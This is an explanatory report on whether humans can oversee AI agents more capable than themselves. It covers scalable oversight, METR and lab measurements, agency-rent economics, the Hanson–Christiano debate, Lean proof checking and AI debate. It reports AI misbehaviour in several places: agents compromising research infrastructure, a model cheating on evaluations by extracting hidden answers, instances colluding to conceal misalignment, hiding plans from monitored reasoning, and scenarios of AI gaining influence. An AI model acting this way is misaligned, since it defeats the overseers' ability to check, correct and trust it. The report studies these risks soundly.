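# Whether Humans Could Manage a Much Smarter AI, and What AI Managers Would Mean for Human Ones

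## What managing a more capable AI would involve

Companies now give long tasks to AI agents and make a person responsible for the results. An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, with little detailed instruction. The person responsible for an agent does much of what a manager of people does. This is familiar work if she could have done the task herself, or could at least tell good work from bad, but it becomes difficult when the agent is more capable than she is.

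Suppose a railway planner asks an AI agent for a new timetable for a crowded single-track line. A few hours later, the agent gives her a timetable with six more trains a day and a sixty-page proof that no combination of delays can put two trains on the same stretch of track at once. She has planned timetables for twenty years, but neither she nor anyone else in her office can follow the proof past its second page. The regulator wants her signature, but it is not obvious what else she contributes.

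### Which parts of the job need understanding

Management here means setting goals, assigning work, monitoring it, judging it, intervening, and answering for the result. Only some of these tasks require the manager to understand the AI's work.

| Function | What the planner does | Must she understand the proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Set goals | Decides that the line needs more trains, and how much lateness passengers will put up with | No, though she must know what the railway and its passengers want |
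| Assign | Gives the job to this AI agent rather than to another one or to a consultancy | No; a track record will do |
| Monitor | Watches which data the AI agent uses and which systems it touches | In part: she can spot a forbidden action, but not a bad step in the reasoning |
| Judge | Decides whether the timetable is safe and the proof correct | Yes, unless she has a substitute for understanding |
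| Intervene | Stops the work, sends it back or changes it | To change it, yes; to stop it, no |
| Answer for the result | Defends the timetable to the regulator and takes the blame after a collision | Not formally |

She has the most trouble judging the AI's work. She can run the timetable through a simulator, try it on a quiet Sunday, ask a second AI system to look for errors, or pay a university mathematician to read the proof. These checks all give her some evidence, but they miss different kinds of errors. For example, ten thousand simulated days may well not include the one combination of delays that the proof was meant to rule out.

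Monitoring and intervening both depend on judging, though less than one might expect. Switching something off requires authority and a reason, but often little insight into the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how the company's researchers use AI, describes an example. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service on which it ran its training environments. It then restored the service under heavier restrictions and kept part of its training on hold for two weeks while it strengthened its defences and monitoring. The shutdown required someone to notice the break-in and someone with the power to act, while the repairs required people who understood the systems.

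The capability gap affects goal-setting more than the table suggests. If the planner asks for fewer late trains, the AI agent can meet that goal with a timetable that cancels any train about to be late. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on making AI systems act as people intend, describes the same problem in training. It is called reward hacking, and it happens when a system scores well on a measure that is easy to optimise but falls short of what people wanted. An instruction to an AI agent is not a training reward, but the planner's position is similar. She has to know something about how the work is done to foresee the loophole, and the further ahead of her the agent is, the more loopholes she will fail to anticipate.

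Oversight is the part of management that involves monitoring, judging and intervening. It is meaningful only if it would change the outcome in some cases that matter. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let a weaker overseer reliably judge a stronger system, often with help from other AI systems. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the problem of supervising a system that may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. They want supervision that keeps working after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model has knowledge its overseers lack or is actively misleading them.

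### Smarter at what, and than whom

The phrase "the task at hand" matters in that definition because the capability gap, meaning how far the managed system exceeds its overseer, can be wide on one task and absent or reversed on the next. The AI agent in the example may be far better than the planner at combinatorics but not know that the drivers at one depot will refuse the early shift. So nobody can check a claim that an AI is much smarter than its manager without knowing which task the claim is about.

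The best-known measure of AI progress covers only software tasks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, rates each model by how long a human programmer would need for the tasks it can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that this figure rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, though the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. By June, *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, was citing a newer METR finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

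These numbers do not measure the size of the gap, since a programmer with twelve hours can finish a twelve-hour task too. Lee also points out that the tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether somebody did it well. The measured progress is therefore mostly on tasks that a manager can check by running a test, even if she does not understand the work. The series gives little evidence either way about less clearly defined tasks, where she would need her own judgement.

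The unevenness shows up inside a single workplace. OpenAI's staff report that AI agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Over the same months high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text that the AI agents produced. (That is a measure of what researchers ask for, which may not be what the AI agents could do.)

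The gap also depends on who the overseer is and how much time she has. Bowman and colleagues gave 100 difficult exam questions to five people, expecting all five to know less than the model. One of them, working without the model's help, scored 84% and beat the model's best result. The other four scored 57%, below the model. On a second task, answering questions about short stories, one participant scored 89% and the rest 49%. The researchers excluded both high scorers from their results because the experiment needed people who lacked something the model had. On the story questions, the researchers had created the gap by setting a time limit. Participants had five minutes, and the stories ran to about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Many managers work under similar time limits, and a manager responsible for the output of thirty AI agents certainly does.

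Even on a single task, "smarter" covers at least three situations. In the mildest, the AI agent is better than its overseer but not better than the best people. The planner then has something like an ordinary staffing problem, which she can solve by finding a mathematician. Bowman and colleagues build their experiments around this case, using a design they call sandwiching. The model is more capable than the non-experts who must supervise it but less capable than the experts, who take no part until the end, when they mark the result to catch mistakes before they have consequences.

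Once the AI agent is better than any human at the task, no expert can say with authority how often the overseers go wrong. People may still be able to judge work they could not have produced, as when specialists follow a finished proof that none of them could have found. Bowman and colleagues hope to develop techniques reliable enough on sandwiched tasks that people could trust them when no human expert can check the results. An experiment that includes experts cannot fully test whether that reliability would carry over.

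The hardest case is work beyond human explanation, where no correct account of why the timetable is safe would be simple enough for a person to follow, even with unlimited time and teaching. A manager would then have to rely on evidence from outside the reasoning, such as simulations, trial runs, the AI agent's past record and the judgments of other AI systems. But she should be slow to conclude that she is in this position. Ji and colleagues note that a system trained on human feedback can influence that feedback, for instance by giving answers that people find hard to understand and judge. A proof may be impenetrable because the mathematics is deep, or because nobody pressed the AI agent for a clearer one.

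### Where things stood in late 2026

The clearest public figures come from AI companies' accounts of their own research, though these are unusual workplaces because so many of their staff understand AI well. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models carry out. Claude "leads" 26% of that work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" has a technical meaning here, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. Anthropic uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. "Leads" is AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic puts more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above, where the AI at least does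 large portions of a task under close human direction, and none of it at AL5.

OpenAI published its own numbers the same month. It says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI takes this as a sign that AI agents still need significant steering. The figure is fair evidence for that, but it does not show how many of those tasks would have failed without intervention. It also covers only tasks whose outcome an automated classifier could determine, which are presumably among the easier ones to judge.

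Both sets of figures come from the companies themselves. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The closest thing to an outside check came on 5 November 2026, after METR had spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from their use of AI models as research assistants, with "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI cannot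 yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. On those contributions, then, humans are still more capable than AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine the grounds for this conclusion very closely.

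Some of the six functions have been automated more than others. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Monitoring is much more automated. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 out of more than a billion that month. A separate system reviews the record afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person.

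The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code has become what limits the whole process. This could mean that the reviewers' checking is valuable, or that the company has a reason to automate it next.

Even goal-setting may not remain a human task. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Fortune (2026) says this system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. OpenAI says the system would work under human supervision. The two descriptions are compatible only if a person can still supervise research when she neither chose the question nor could have answered it.

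The first of this report's two questions is what a human manager or overseer contributes when the system she manages is far more capable than she is. The answer may differ across the six functions and the three sizes of capability gap. The second question, which depends on the first, is whether AI agents that direct and check other AI agents will leave human managers without work. An employer has a reason to keep a human manager only if some function still goes better with a human doing it, or if regulators, customers or courts insist on a human regardless. Even then, the work could require very few people, because one planner can sign many timetables.

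## The analogy with a manager who understands less than the staff

The railway planner would not be the first person to answer for work she cannot follow. Most American hospitals have a chief executive who never trained as a doctor, yet who directs surgeons. Someone who is optimistic about managing AI can build an argument on cases like this:

1. Managers often direct specialists whose work they could not do themselves.
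2. They succeed by certain methods. They look at the specialist's track record, watch how the work turns out, consult rival experts, rely on motives that they share with the specialist, and punish bad work.
3. The same methods are available when the specialist is an AI agent.
4. So people can manage AI agents that are more capable than they are.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, but the earlier steps also need checking, because managers who do not understand the work might be managing it badly.

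### How well managers do without the specialists' knowledge

Many bosses could not do their staff's jobs. *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) uses a British survey from 2000 in which about 1,600 workers rated how true it was that their supervisor could do their job if they were away. The average answer was 2.5 on a scale from 1 (not true at all) to 4 (very true).

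Workers were happier when their supervisor could do their job. The highest rating on that question went with about 0.4 points more job satisfaction, on a seven-point scale, than the lowest. The survey also asked whether the supervisor knew her own job well, and there the difference was nearly a full point. With both answers in one equation, the effect of being able to do the worker's job fell by more than half, from 0.13 points per step to 0.055, while the effect of the supervisor knowing her own job barely moved, from 0.305 to 0.279. These workers seem to have cared more about whether the supervisor was good at her own job than whether she could do theirs, which is mildly encouraging for the planner.

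The same researchers found a similar pattern in American surveys of about 27,000 employees from 1979 to 1988. Workers with the most competent supervisors were nearly a point more satisfied, on a four-point scale, than those with the least competent. The effect was smaller but did not disappear among people who stayed in the same job at the same workplace. This is weak evidence about managing AI, because workers rated their own supervisors, supervisors were not randomly assigned, and the surveys measured satisfaction rather than output. It is also unclear what the equivalent of job satisfaction would be for AI agents.

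Hospitals allow a more direct comparison, because some have a doctor in charge and others do not. Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, looked up who ran the 100 highest-ranked American hospitals in each of three fields (cancer, digestive disorders and heart treatment). Doctors ran 51 of the cancer hospitals, 34 of the digestive ones and 37 of the heart ones, but only 235 of the 6,500 hospitals in the country. Having a doctor in charge was associated with a score 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality index. Goodall notes that this does not prove that doctors make better chief executives, since the best hospitals may just be more inclined to hire them.

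Better evidence, from a reform in Chile, points the other way. In 2004 doctors ran 99% of Chile's public hospitals. A new system then opened the job of running them to public competition and raised the pay. Because hospitals adopted the system at different times, *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero, 2025) could compare those that had adopted it with those that had not. Over the three years after adoption, the death rate in hospital fell by about 8%, from a starting average of 2.6% of patients. The researchers checked whether the hospitals had started admitting healthier people and found no sign of it.

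The new system displaced doctors who had no management training. Their successors included both doctors and non-doctors who had studied management. Most of the improvement came under chief executives with management training, and among those, doctors did no better than non-doctors. Muñoz and Otero add that the training may not be the cause, since better managers may be more likely to study management. Chief executives may also matter less elsewhere. According to Muñoz and Otero, *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) found little evidence that chief executives affected the performance of English public hospitals.

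So someone who cannot treat patients can apparently run a hospital as well as someone who can. But a hospital's chief executive employs many people who can judge the operations for her, and the state counts the deaths. The Chilean result shows that a manager can leave the judging to others who understand the work, but not whether she could manage work that nobody understands.

*The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) estimates how much a good boss adds to a team's output. It uses four years of records from a large service company where a computer timed every transaction, covering 23,878 workers, 1,940 bosses and about 5.7 million days of individual work. Workers changed bosses three or four times a year, so the economists could compare the same person's output under different bosses. Replacing a boss in the bottom 10% with one in the top 10% raised the output of a nine-person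 team by about as much as hiring a tenth worker.

That large effect is unlikely to carry over to AI agents. The bosses in this company mostly taught and motivated people, and had little to do with assigning tasks or hiring. A manager cannot teach a job to an AI agent that already does it better than she does, and the agent does not need her encouragement. Lazear and colleagues also estimate that the average boss is about 1.75 times as productive as the average worker. To get this number, they had to assume that a boss near the bottom of the range is worth as much as a worker near the top, on the grounds that companies promote their best workers. The planner, by contrast, is worse at the work than the AI agents she manages.

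The gaps between people in these studies are also small. At the service company, a worker who was better than nine-tenths of his colleagues handled about 12 transactions an hour, while the average was 10.3. Routine work limits how far one worker can outperform another, and a surgeon and an administrator differ by much more, but mostly in years of training. The administrator could have gone to medical school herself, she can follow the surgeon if he explains slowly, and he has no more hours in a day than she does. If she distrusts him, other surgeons can look at the same scans. None of these studies includes a specialist who is better than every person the manager could consult, let alone one whose reasoning no person could follow.

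### What each method depends on

Watching how the work turns out is the most useful of the five methods, because a manager can often see that something worked without knowing why. This method only works if the result she sees is the one she wanted.

An evaluation that METR (2026) published in June shows how this can go wrong. METR was estimating the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested on the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden methods to score better. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a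 hidden set of tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR's estimate of what the model could do depended heavily on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
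| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same test. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was probably not significantly more capable than the best existing models.

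These testers did not face a very large capability gap. They could recognise the cheating once they found it, and they could read the model's written reasoning. With a larger gap, they would presumably miss more of the cheating and count what they missed as success. A manager who checks only whether the tests passed is already liable to do the same.

Some results also arrive too rarely to help much. Chilean hospitals treat enough patients, and enough of them die, for an 8% change to show up within three years. The planner has only one railway line, and if her new timetable had a flaw that caused a collision on one day in a thousand, there would still be about a 69% chance of no collision in the first year.

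A track record is made up of such results, so it has the same weaknesses. If the planner could only check the AI agent's easy timetables, she can only learn from its record how it does on those. An AI agent does have the advantage that she can give it a thousand practice problems, which a surgeon would refuse to do. But developers often replace their models, and a new model may not behave like the old one.

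Practice problems are also less informative if the AI agent can recognise a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR was still somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. By the same reasoning, METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to avoid detection, whereas a surgeon's clean record does not usually raise this suspicion.

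Rival experts can fill some of the gaps. A patient who doubts her surgeon can ask another one, who trained elsewhere and loses nothing by disagreeing. The planner could easily get fifty second opinions from AI systems, but if they all come from the same model, they may share a blind spot. Instances of the same model may also protect one another. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to instruct another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning that it was pursuing something other than what its developers intended. Researchers have proposed making AI systems argue against each other in front of a weaker judge, which would give at least one of them a reason to point out flaws.

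Shared motives make it much easier to manage human staff who know more than their manager. The hospital's chief executive knows what tempts surgeons, because money, status and an early finish tempt her too. She also knows that nearly all of them would be horrified to kill a patient, so she knows where to look for trouble and where she can relax. Some of this knowledge may carry over to AI models, because they learn from human writing and developers train them to be helpful, though an AI agent doesn't need money or want to finish early.

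But it may have other reasons to depart from its instructions that are harder to guess. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), a paper on systems in which AI agents work for one another, cites recent evidence that AI agents acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and are willing to deceive people. METR's results do not establish that much, but they do show that a model can behave in a way that would surprise a manager who expected it to act like a conscientious human programmer.

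The remaining method is punishment. A hospital can dismiss a surgeon, a regulator can take away his licence and a patient can sue him. These threats work because he has a career and a house to lose. In a study of how agency law and theory apply to AI agents, Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all be ineffective against systems that make decisions people can't interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. The planner can stop using the AI agent or sue the company that sold it. The company will care about that, but whether the AI agent behaves differently depends on what the company does next.

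The company can retrain the model, which no hospital can do to a surgeon. In principle this is far more powerful than a fine, but it corrects only the misbehaviour that the company detects, and it can make detection harder. If developers penalise a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to leave the plan out of its written reasoning and cheat anyway. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training its models against the contents of that reasoning.

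All five methods require a manager to get information that her staff do not control, but none requires her to be cleverer than they are. The optimist's argument holds up reasonably well where she can get such information, as with a program that either runs or crashes, and poorly where the AI agent is her main source of information about its own work.

### What it costs not to see the work

Economists have long studied this problem as one between a principal, who wants something done, and a delegate (usually called an "agent"), who does it. When the principal cannot see everything the delegate knows and does, the delegate may be able to collect more than the work costs it. Economists call this surplus "agency rent".

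An invented example shows where the rent comes from. Suppose the planner hires a delegate to fix a fault in her timetable. Careful work costs the delegate 10 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. She can see whether the fault is gone, but not whether the delegate worked carefully. She cannot fine it for failing, so she can only offer a bonus for success.

If the bonus is *B*, a careful delegate expects 0.8*B* − 10 and an idle one expects 0.4*B*. The delegate has reason to work carefully only if 0.8*B* − 10 is at least 0.4*B*, so the bonus has to be at least 25. With a bonus of 25, a careful delegate receives 0.8 × 25 = 20 on average. Its effort costs 10, and the other 10 is agency rent. If the planner could watch it work, she would need to pay only 10.

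Now suppose the fault often disappears without any effort, so that an idle delegate succeeds with probability 0.6. Success is now weaker evidence of effort, and the planner has to pay much more to make effort worthwhile:

| Chance of success if idle | Chance of success if careful | Smallest bonus that works | Average payment | Cost of effort | Agency rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
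| 0.6 | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

In general, if effort costs *c* and raises the chance of success from *q* to *p*, the bonus must be *c*/(*p* − *q*) and the rent is *cq*/(*p* − *q*). The rent grows without limit as *q* approaches *p*, and when careless work looks successful as often as careful work does, no bonus will motivate the staff to make the effort.

The planner may decide that the rent is not worth paying. Suppose a working timetable is worth 100 to her. When idle work succeeds with probability 0.4, she pays for effort, because that leaves her with 80 − 20 = 60 on average, while an idle delegate with no bonus would leave her with 40. When idle work succeeds with probability 0.6, paying for effort would leave her with 80 − 40 = 40 and idleness with 60, so she accepts idleness. Poor observation still causes a loss here, even though the delegate collects no rent, because careful work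 would have been worth an extra 20 to her and cost the delegate only 10.

These formulas have no term for intelligence. They already assume that the delegate works out its best response perfectly, and the rent tripled only because success became a poorer guide to effort. A more capable delegate could reduce the rent. If careful work succeeded with probability 0.95 and idle work still with 0.4, the rent would fall to about 7. But a more capable delegate might be better at making careless work look successful. If idle work appeared successful with probability 0.75 and careful work with probability 0.8, the bonus would have to be 200 and the rent would be 150. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating resembles this, because the model could earn a passing score without solving the problem.

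The rent also depends on the planner's inability to punish. If she could charge the delegate 10 in advance and then offer the bonus of 25, a careful delegate in the original example would only break even, and the rent would disappear. This is one reason it matters that an AI agent has nothing to lose. It also draws no salary, so its "rent" would have to be something else it could use for its own purposes, such as computing power.

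### Whether a smarter delegate is a more dangerous one

The economist Robin Hanson thinks this research should make people less worried about AI. He argued this in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had described how people might gradually lose control.

Christiano argues that some goals are much easier to measure than others. Trial and error can find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't help him decide whether he *should*. Christiano expects AI to help more with easily measured goals than with the others. Companies would get better at raising profits by manipulating their customers, and police forces would get better at reducing complaints while giving people a false sense of security. Human decisions would matter less and less, perhaps without everyone ever agreeing that something had gone wrong. He also fears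 that some AI systems would come to seek influence for its own sake, and would meet people's standards only until a crisis let them stop.

Hanson reads this as a prediction that agency rents and failures will grow so quickly that AI leaves people worse off. He accepts that both will grow. If AI lets people do twice as much, he thinks it plausible that they will also lose about twice as much through imperfect delegation, which would still leave them ahead. The losses would have to grow much faster than the gains to cause a catastrophe, and he knows of nothing in the economics of delegation that supports that.

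According to Hanson, economists have found that delegation is harder when more of what the delegate knows and does is hidden, when results are noisier, when each delegate is more unusual and when delegates can coordinate more easily. They have not found that smarter delegates are worse, all else equal. Their models typically assume a perfectly rational delegate, and the resulting rents are usually modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs help running the kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable advisers, and even less obvious that the child would do worst with the most capable advisers possible. He suspects the opposite, and says that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has the burden of arguing for it.

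The invented example supports Hanson on the narrow point, since intelligence by itself did not change the rent. But his claim applies only when all else is equal, and a delegate far more capable than its principal will usually know more that she does not know and be able to do more that she will not notice. Hanson lists both as things that make delegation harder. Identical copies of one AI model might also find it unusually easy to coordinate. However, AI agents are easy to copy, so a principal may have many to choose from, and competition among them could reduce the rent.

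Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic literature to see how much it could settle. Christiano told them he did not think his scenario needed unusually high rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents, build up wealth and influence over time, and later use them to cause harm. Carlier and Davidson compare this to a worker who spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer. The shooting harms the employer, but that harm is not agency rent. If they are right, Hanson's evidence about the size of rents does not count against Christiano's story.

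They also doubted that the evidence applies to very capable AI. After an extensive search that included talking to several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the delegate. Economists have had little reason to write such papers, and when they study unequal reasoning, they tend to assume the principal reasons better, as when a company exploits its customers' mistakes.

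Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the delegate could take. Carlier and Davidson use an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic. The machine develops a catalyst that works very quickly, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. In a standard model, the principal would have known about the catalyst and could have written a contract that discouraged its use. In Russell's example, the danger arises because nobody thought of the catalyst. Economists have built a few models in which the principal is unaware of some possible actions, but the results follow almost directly from what the economist assumes the principal has overlooked.

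Finally, most models assume that a court will enforce whatever the two sides agree to. Carlier and Davidson think this is plausible while AI systems are about as capable as people, or if other powerful AI systems help with enforcement, but not if AI has become too powerful for human institutions to punish. They expect people would stop using AI systems they could not hold to a contract, but allow that someone under competitive pressure, perhaps in a war, might knowingly take a serious risk.

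Hanson was not persuaded. He pointed out that he had claimed only a burden of argument, not the strong evidence that Carlier and Davidson attributed to him. He also thought their criticism was too easy to make, since thousands of critics have complained that economic theory rests on unproven and often false assumptions, and one could say the same about theory in any field. Real principals are unaware of many things. If models that ignore this had failed to explain a large share of real delegation problems, economists would have had plenty of chances to write better ones. And a model can be useful even if its conclusions follow quickly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand.

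This is a good defence of the theory as an account of human delegation. It supports Hanson's conclusion about AI less well, because the case it leaves out, a delegate much more capable than the principal, is the one in dispute. In a separate discussion, Hanson said that some models pair a limited principal with a perfectly rational delegate and do not show huge extra rents. When a reader asked which models he meant, he linked to three papers. The reader replied that in all of them either the delegate was the limited one or both sides were equally limited. Christiano's side has no better models. So economic theory does not currently show whether a large capability gap is dangerous or safe.

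Hanson also argued that even if delegating to AI turned out to be unusually difficult, there was no reason to work on the problem so long before anyone knew the details. That argument was more convincing before AI agents existed. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol contains such details, including how the model cheated and where the testers' usual measurements stopped working.

Some real child monarchs fared badly. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, mentions Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, whose main administrator deposed him after 36 days. The Guangxu Emperor of China also came to the throne as a small child, and his former regent, the Empress Dowager Cixi, later put him under house arrest. But a list of deposed children leaves out the ones who grew up and reigned, and advisers have overthrown plenty of adult rulers too. If children lost their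 thrones no more often than adults did, this would be some evidence that the gap in ability matters little, but nobody in the exchange supplied the rates.

Armstrong more usefully points out that economists mostly study delegation where institutions are strong and somebody punishes a delegate who goes too far. A twelve-year-old heir with a brilliant lawyer is fairly safe today, because other lawyers can read the accounts and a court can send a thief to prison. Athitayawong had no court of law that could protect him in this way. Somebody with power over the lawyer needs to understand the lawyer's work, but it doesn't have to be the heir.

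## When a weaker overseer can check a stronger system

Checking work is often easier than doing it, and where it is much easier, a person can oversee a system far more capable than she is. Someone who checks a lawyer's work doesn't have to be as clever as the lawyer, and an auditor who could never have devised a fraud can still notice that money left one account and never arrived in another.

In arithmetic, for example, finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes some patience, but checking the answer 83 and 97 takes a single multiplication. The person checking doesn't need to know where the numbers came from, and a superhuman machine would have no better chance than a child of getting a wrong pair accepted.

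A small change to the claim can remove this advantage. A checker can confirm that a program has a security hole just by looking at the right line, if somebody tells her which one. But to confirm that the program has no holes, she has to consider every way someone might attack it, which may be harder than writing the program.

### What kind of test the work allows

The railway planner would have to check the claims about her new timetable in very different ways. A short program can count the trains and confirm that there are six more a day. A program may also be able to check the proof that no combination of delays causes a collision, if the AI agent writes it in a suitable language. When a machine or a short procedure can verify a claim, it hardly matters how much more capable the AI agent is.

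She can test some other claims only by waiting. If the AI agent predicts that the extra trains will attract 2,000 passengers a day, she will know in a year whether it was right, but by then the railway will have bought the trains.

Still other claims have no agreed test. Suppose the timetable gives commuters a faster service by taking away a village's first morning train. Two reasonable people could know everything about the effects and still disagree about whether this was fair, and nothing that happens later will prove either right. The planner has to use her own judgment on such claims, so an AI agent that argues well has the most influence over her here.

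### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Mathematics ought to be a favourable case, because a proof is either valid or not. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company is also releasing versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the proofs without a formal check may contain errors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

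To use Lean, someone first writes the theorem as code, including exact definitions of everything it mentions. That person or an AI model then writes the proof in steps small enough for a computer to confirm that each one follows from what came before. The checking program is far simpler than the model that found the proof, but it rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow, however clever the argument is.

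The other manuscripts needed human readers. OpenAI withdrew three of them the day after release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up about 2% of the collection, but that figure is a poor guide to how many errors remain, because nobody could have read the whole collection in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean check, which make up more than half of the total.

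Experts cannot read quickly enough to fill that gap. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts related to his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean check. Another mathematician found even the list of abstracts, about forty pages long, overwhelming.

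AI-written proofs can also be harder to check than human ones of the same length. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician, helps run First Proof, a challenge that tests AI systems on research-level problems. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he says that AI systems make some mistakes that no human who knew what the words meant would make. Reviewers normally save time by assuming that an author who uses advanced terms correctly also understands the basics. That assumption is unsafe with an AI model, so they have to check the easy steps too.

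Even after a successful Lean check, people still need to check that the code matches the written proof. In September OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then compared the Lean code with the accompanying paper and found that they did not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, but not the one in the paper, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean did not check the proof in the paper.

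The planner could face a similar problem. Her AI agent might give her a valid Lean proof about a railway where trains always brake within the standard distance, but her trains run through a wood and slide on wet leaves every November. Somebody has to compare the definitions in the proof with the actual line. This is much easier than following sixty pages of combinatorics, and it requires knowledge of railways, which she has.

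Lean also could not show whether the results matter. Infobae quotes one mathematician who thinks the release began a new era and another who calls some of the manuscripts AI slop. The two could agree on which proofs are valid and still disagree about how much the results matter.

### Debate, decomposition and AI critics

Few managers oversee work that software can check the way Lean checks a proof. Researchers have proposed several ways to help a weaker overseer judge work without such a check. One of the best known is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. The overseer asks a question with two possible answers, and two AI systems, often copies of the same model, each defend one of them. They take turns arguing and attacking each other's arguments for a fixed number of rounds, and then the overseer picks a winner. If developers train the systems to win, the training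 rewards each for pointing out the other's mistakes, and the overseer only has to judge the specific point in dispute.

Debate depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. This could fail if a dishonest debater made its case so complicated that the honest one could not find the flaw in time, which researchers call the problem of obfuscated arguments. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, mention recent theoretical work on when debate-like methods work despite this problem. The two debaters might also cooperate against the overseer.

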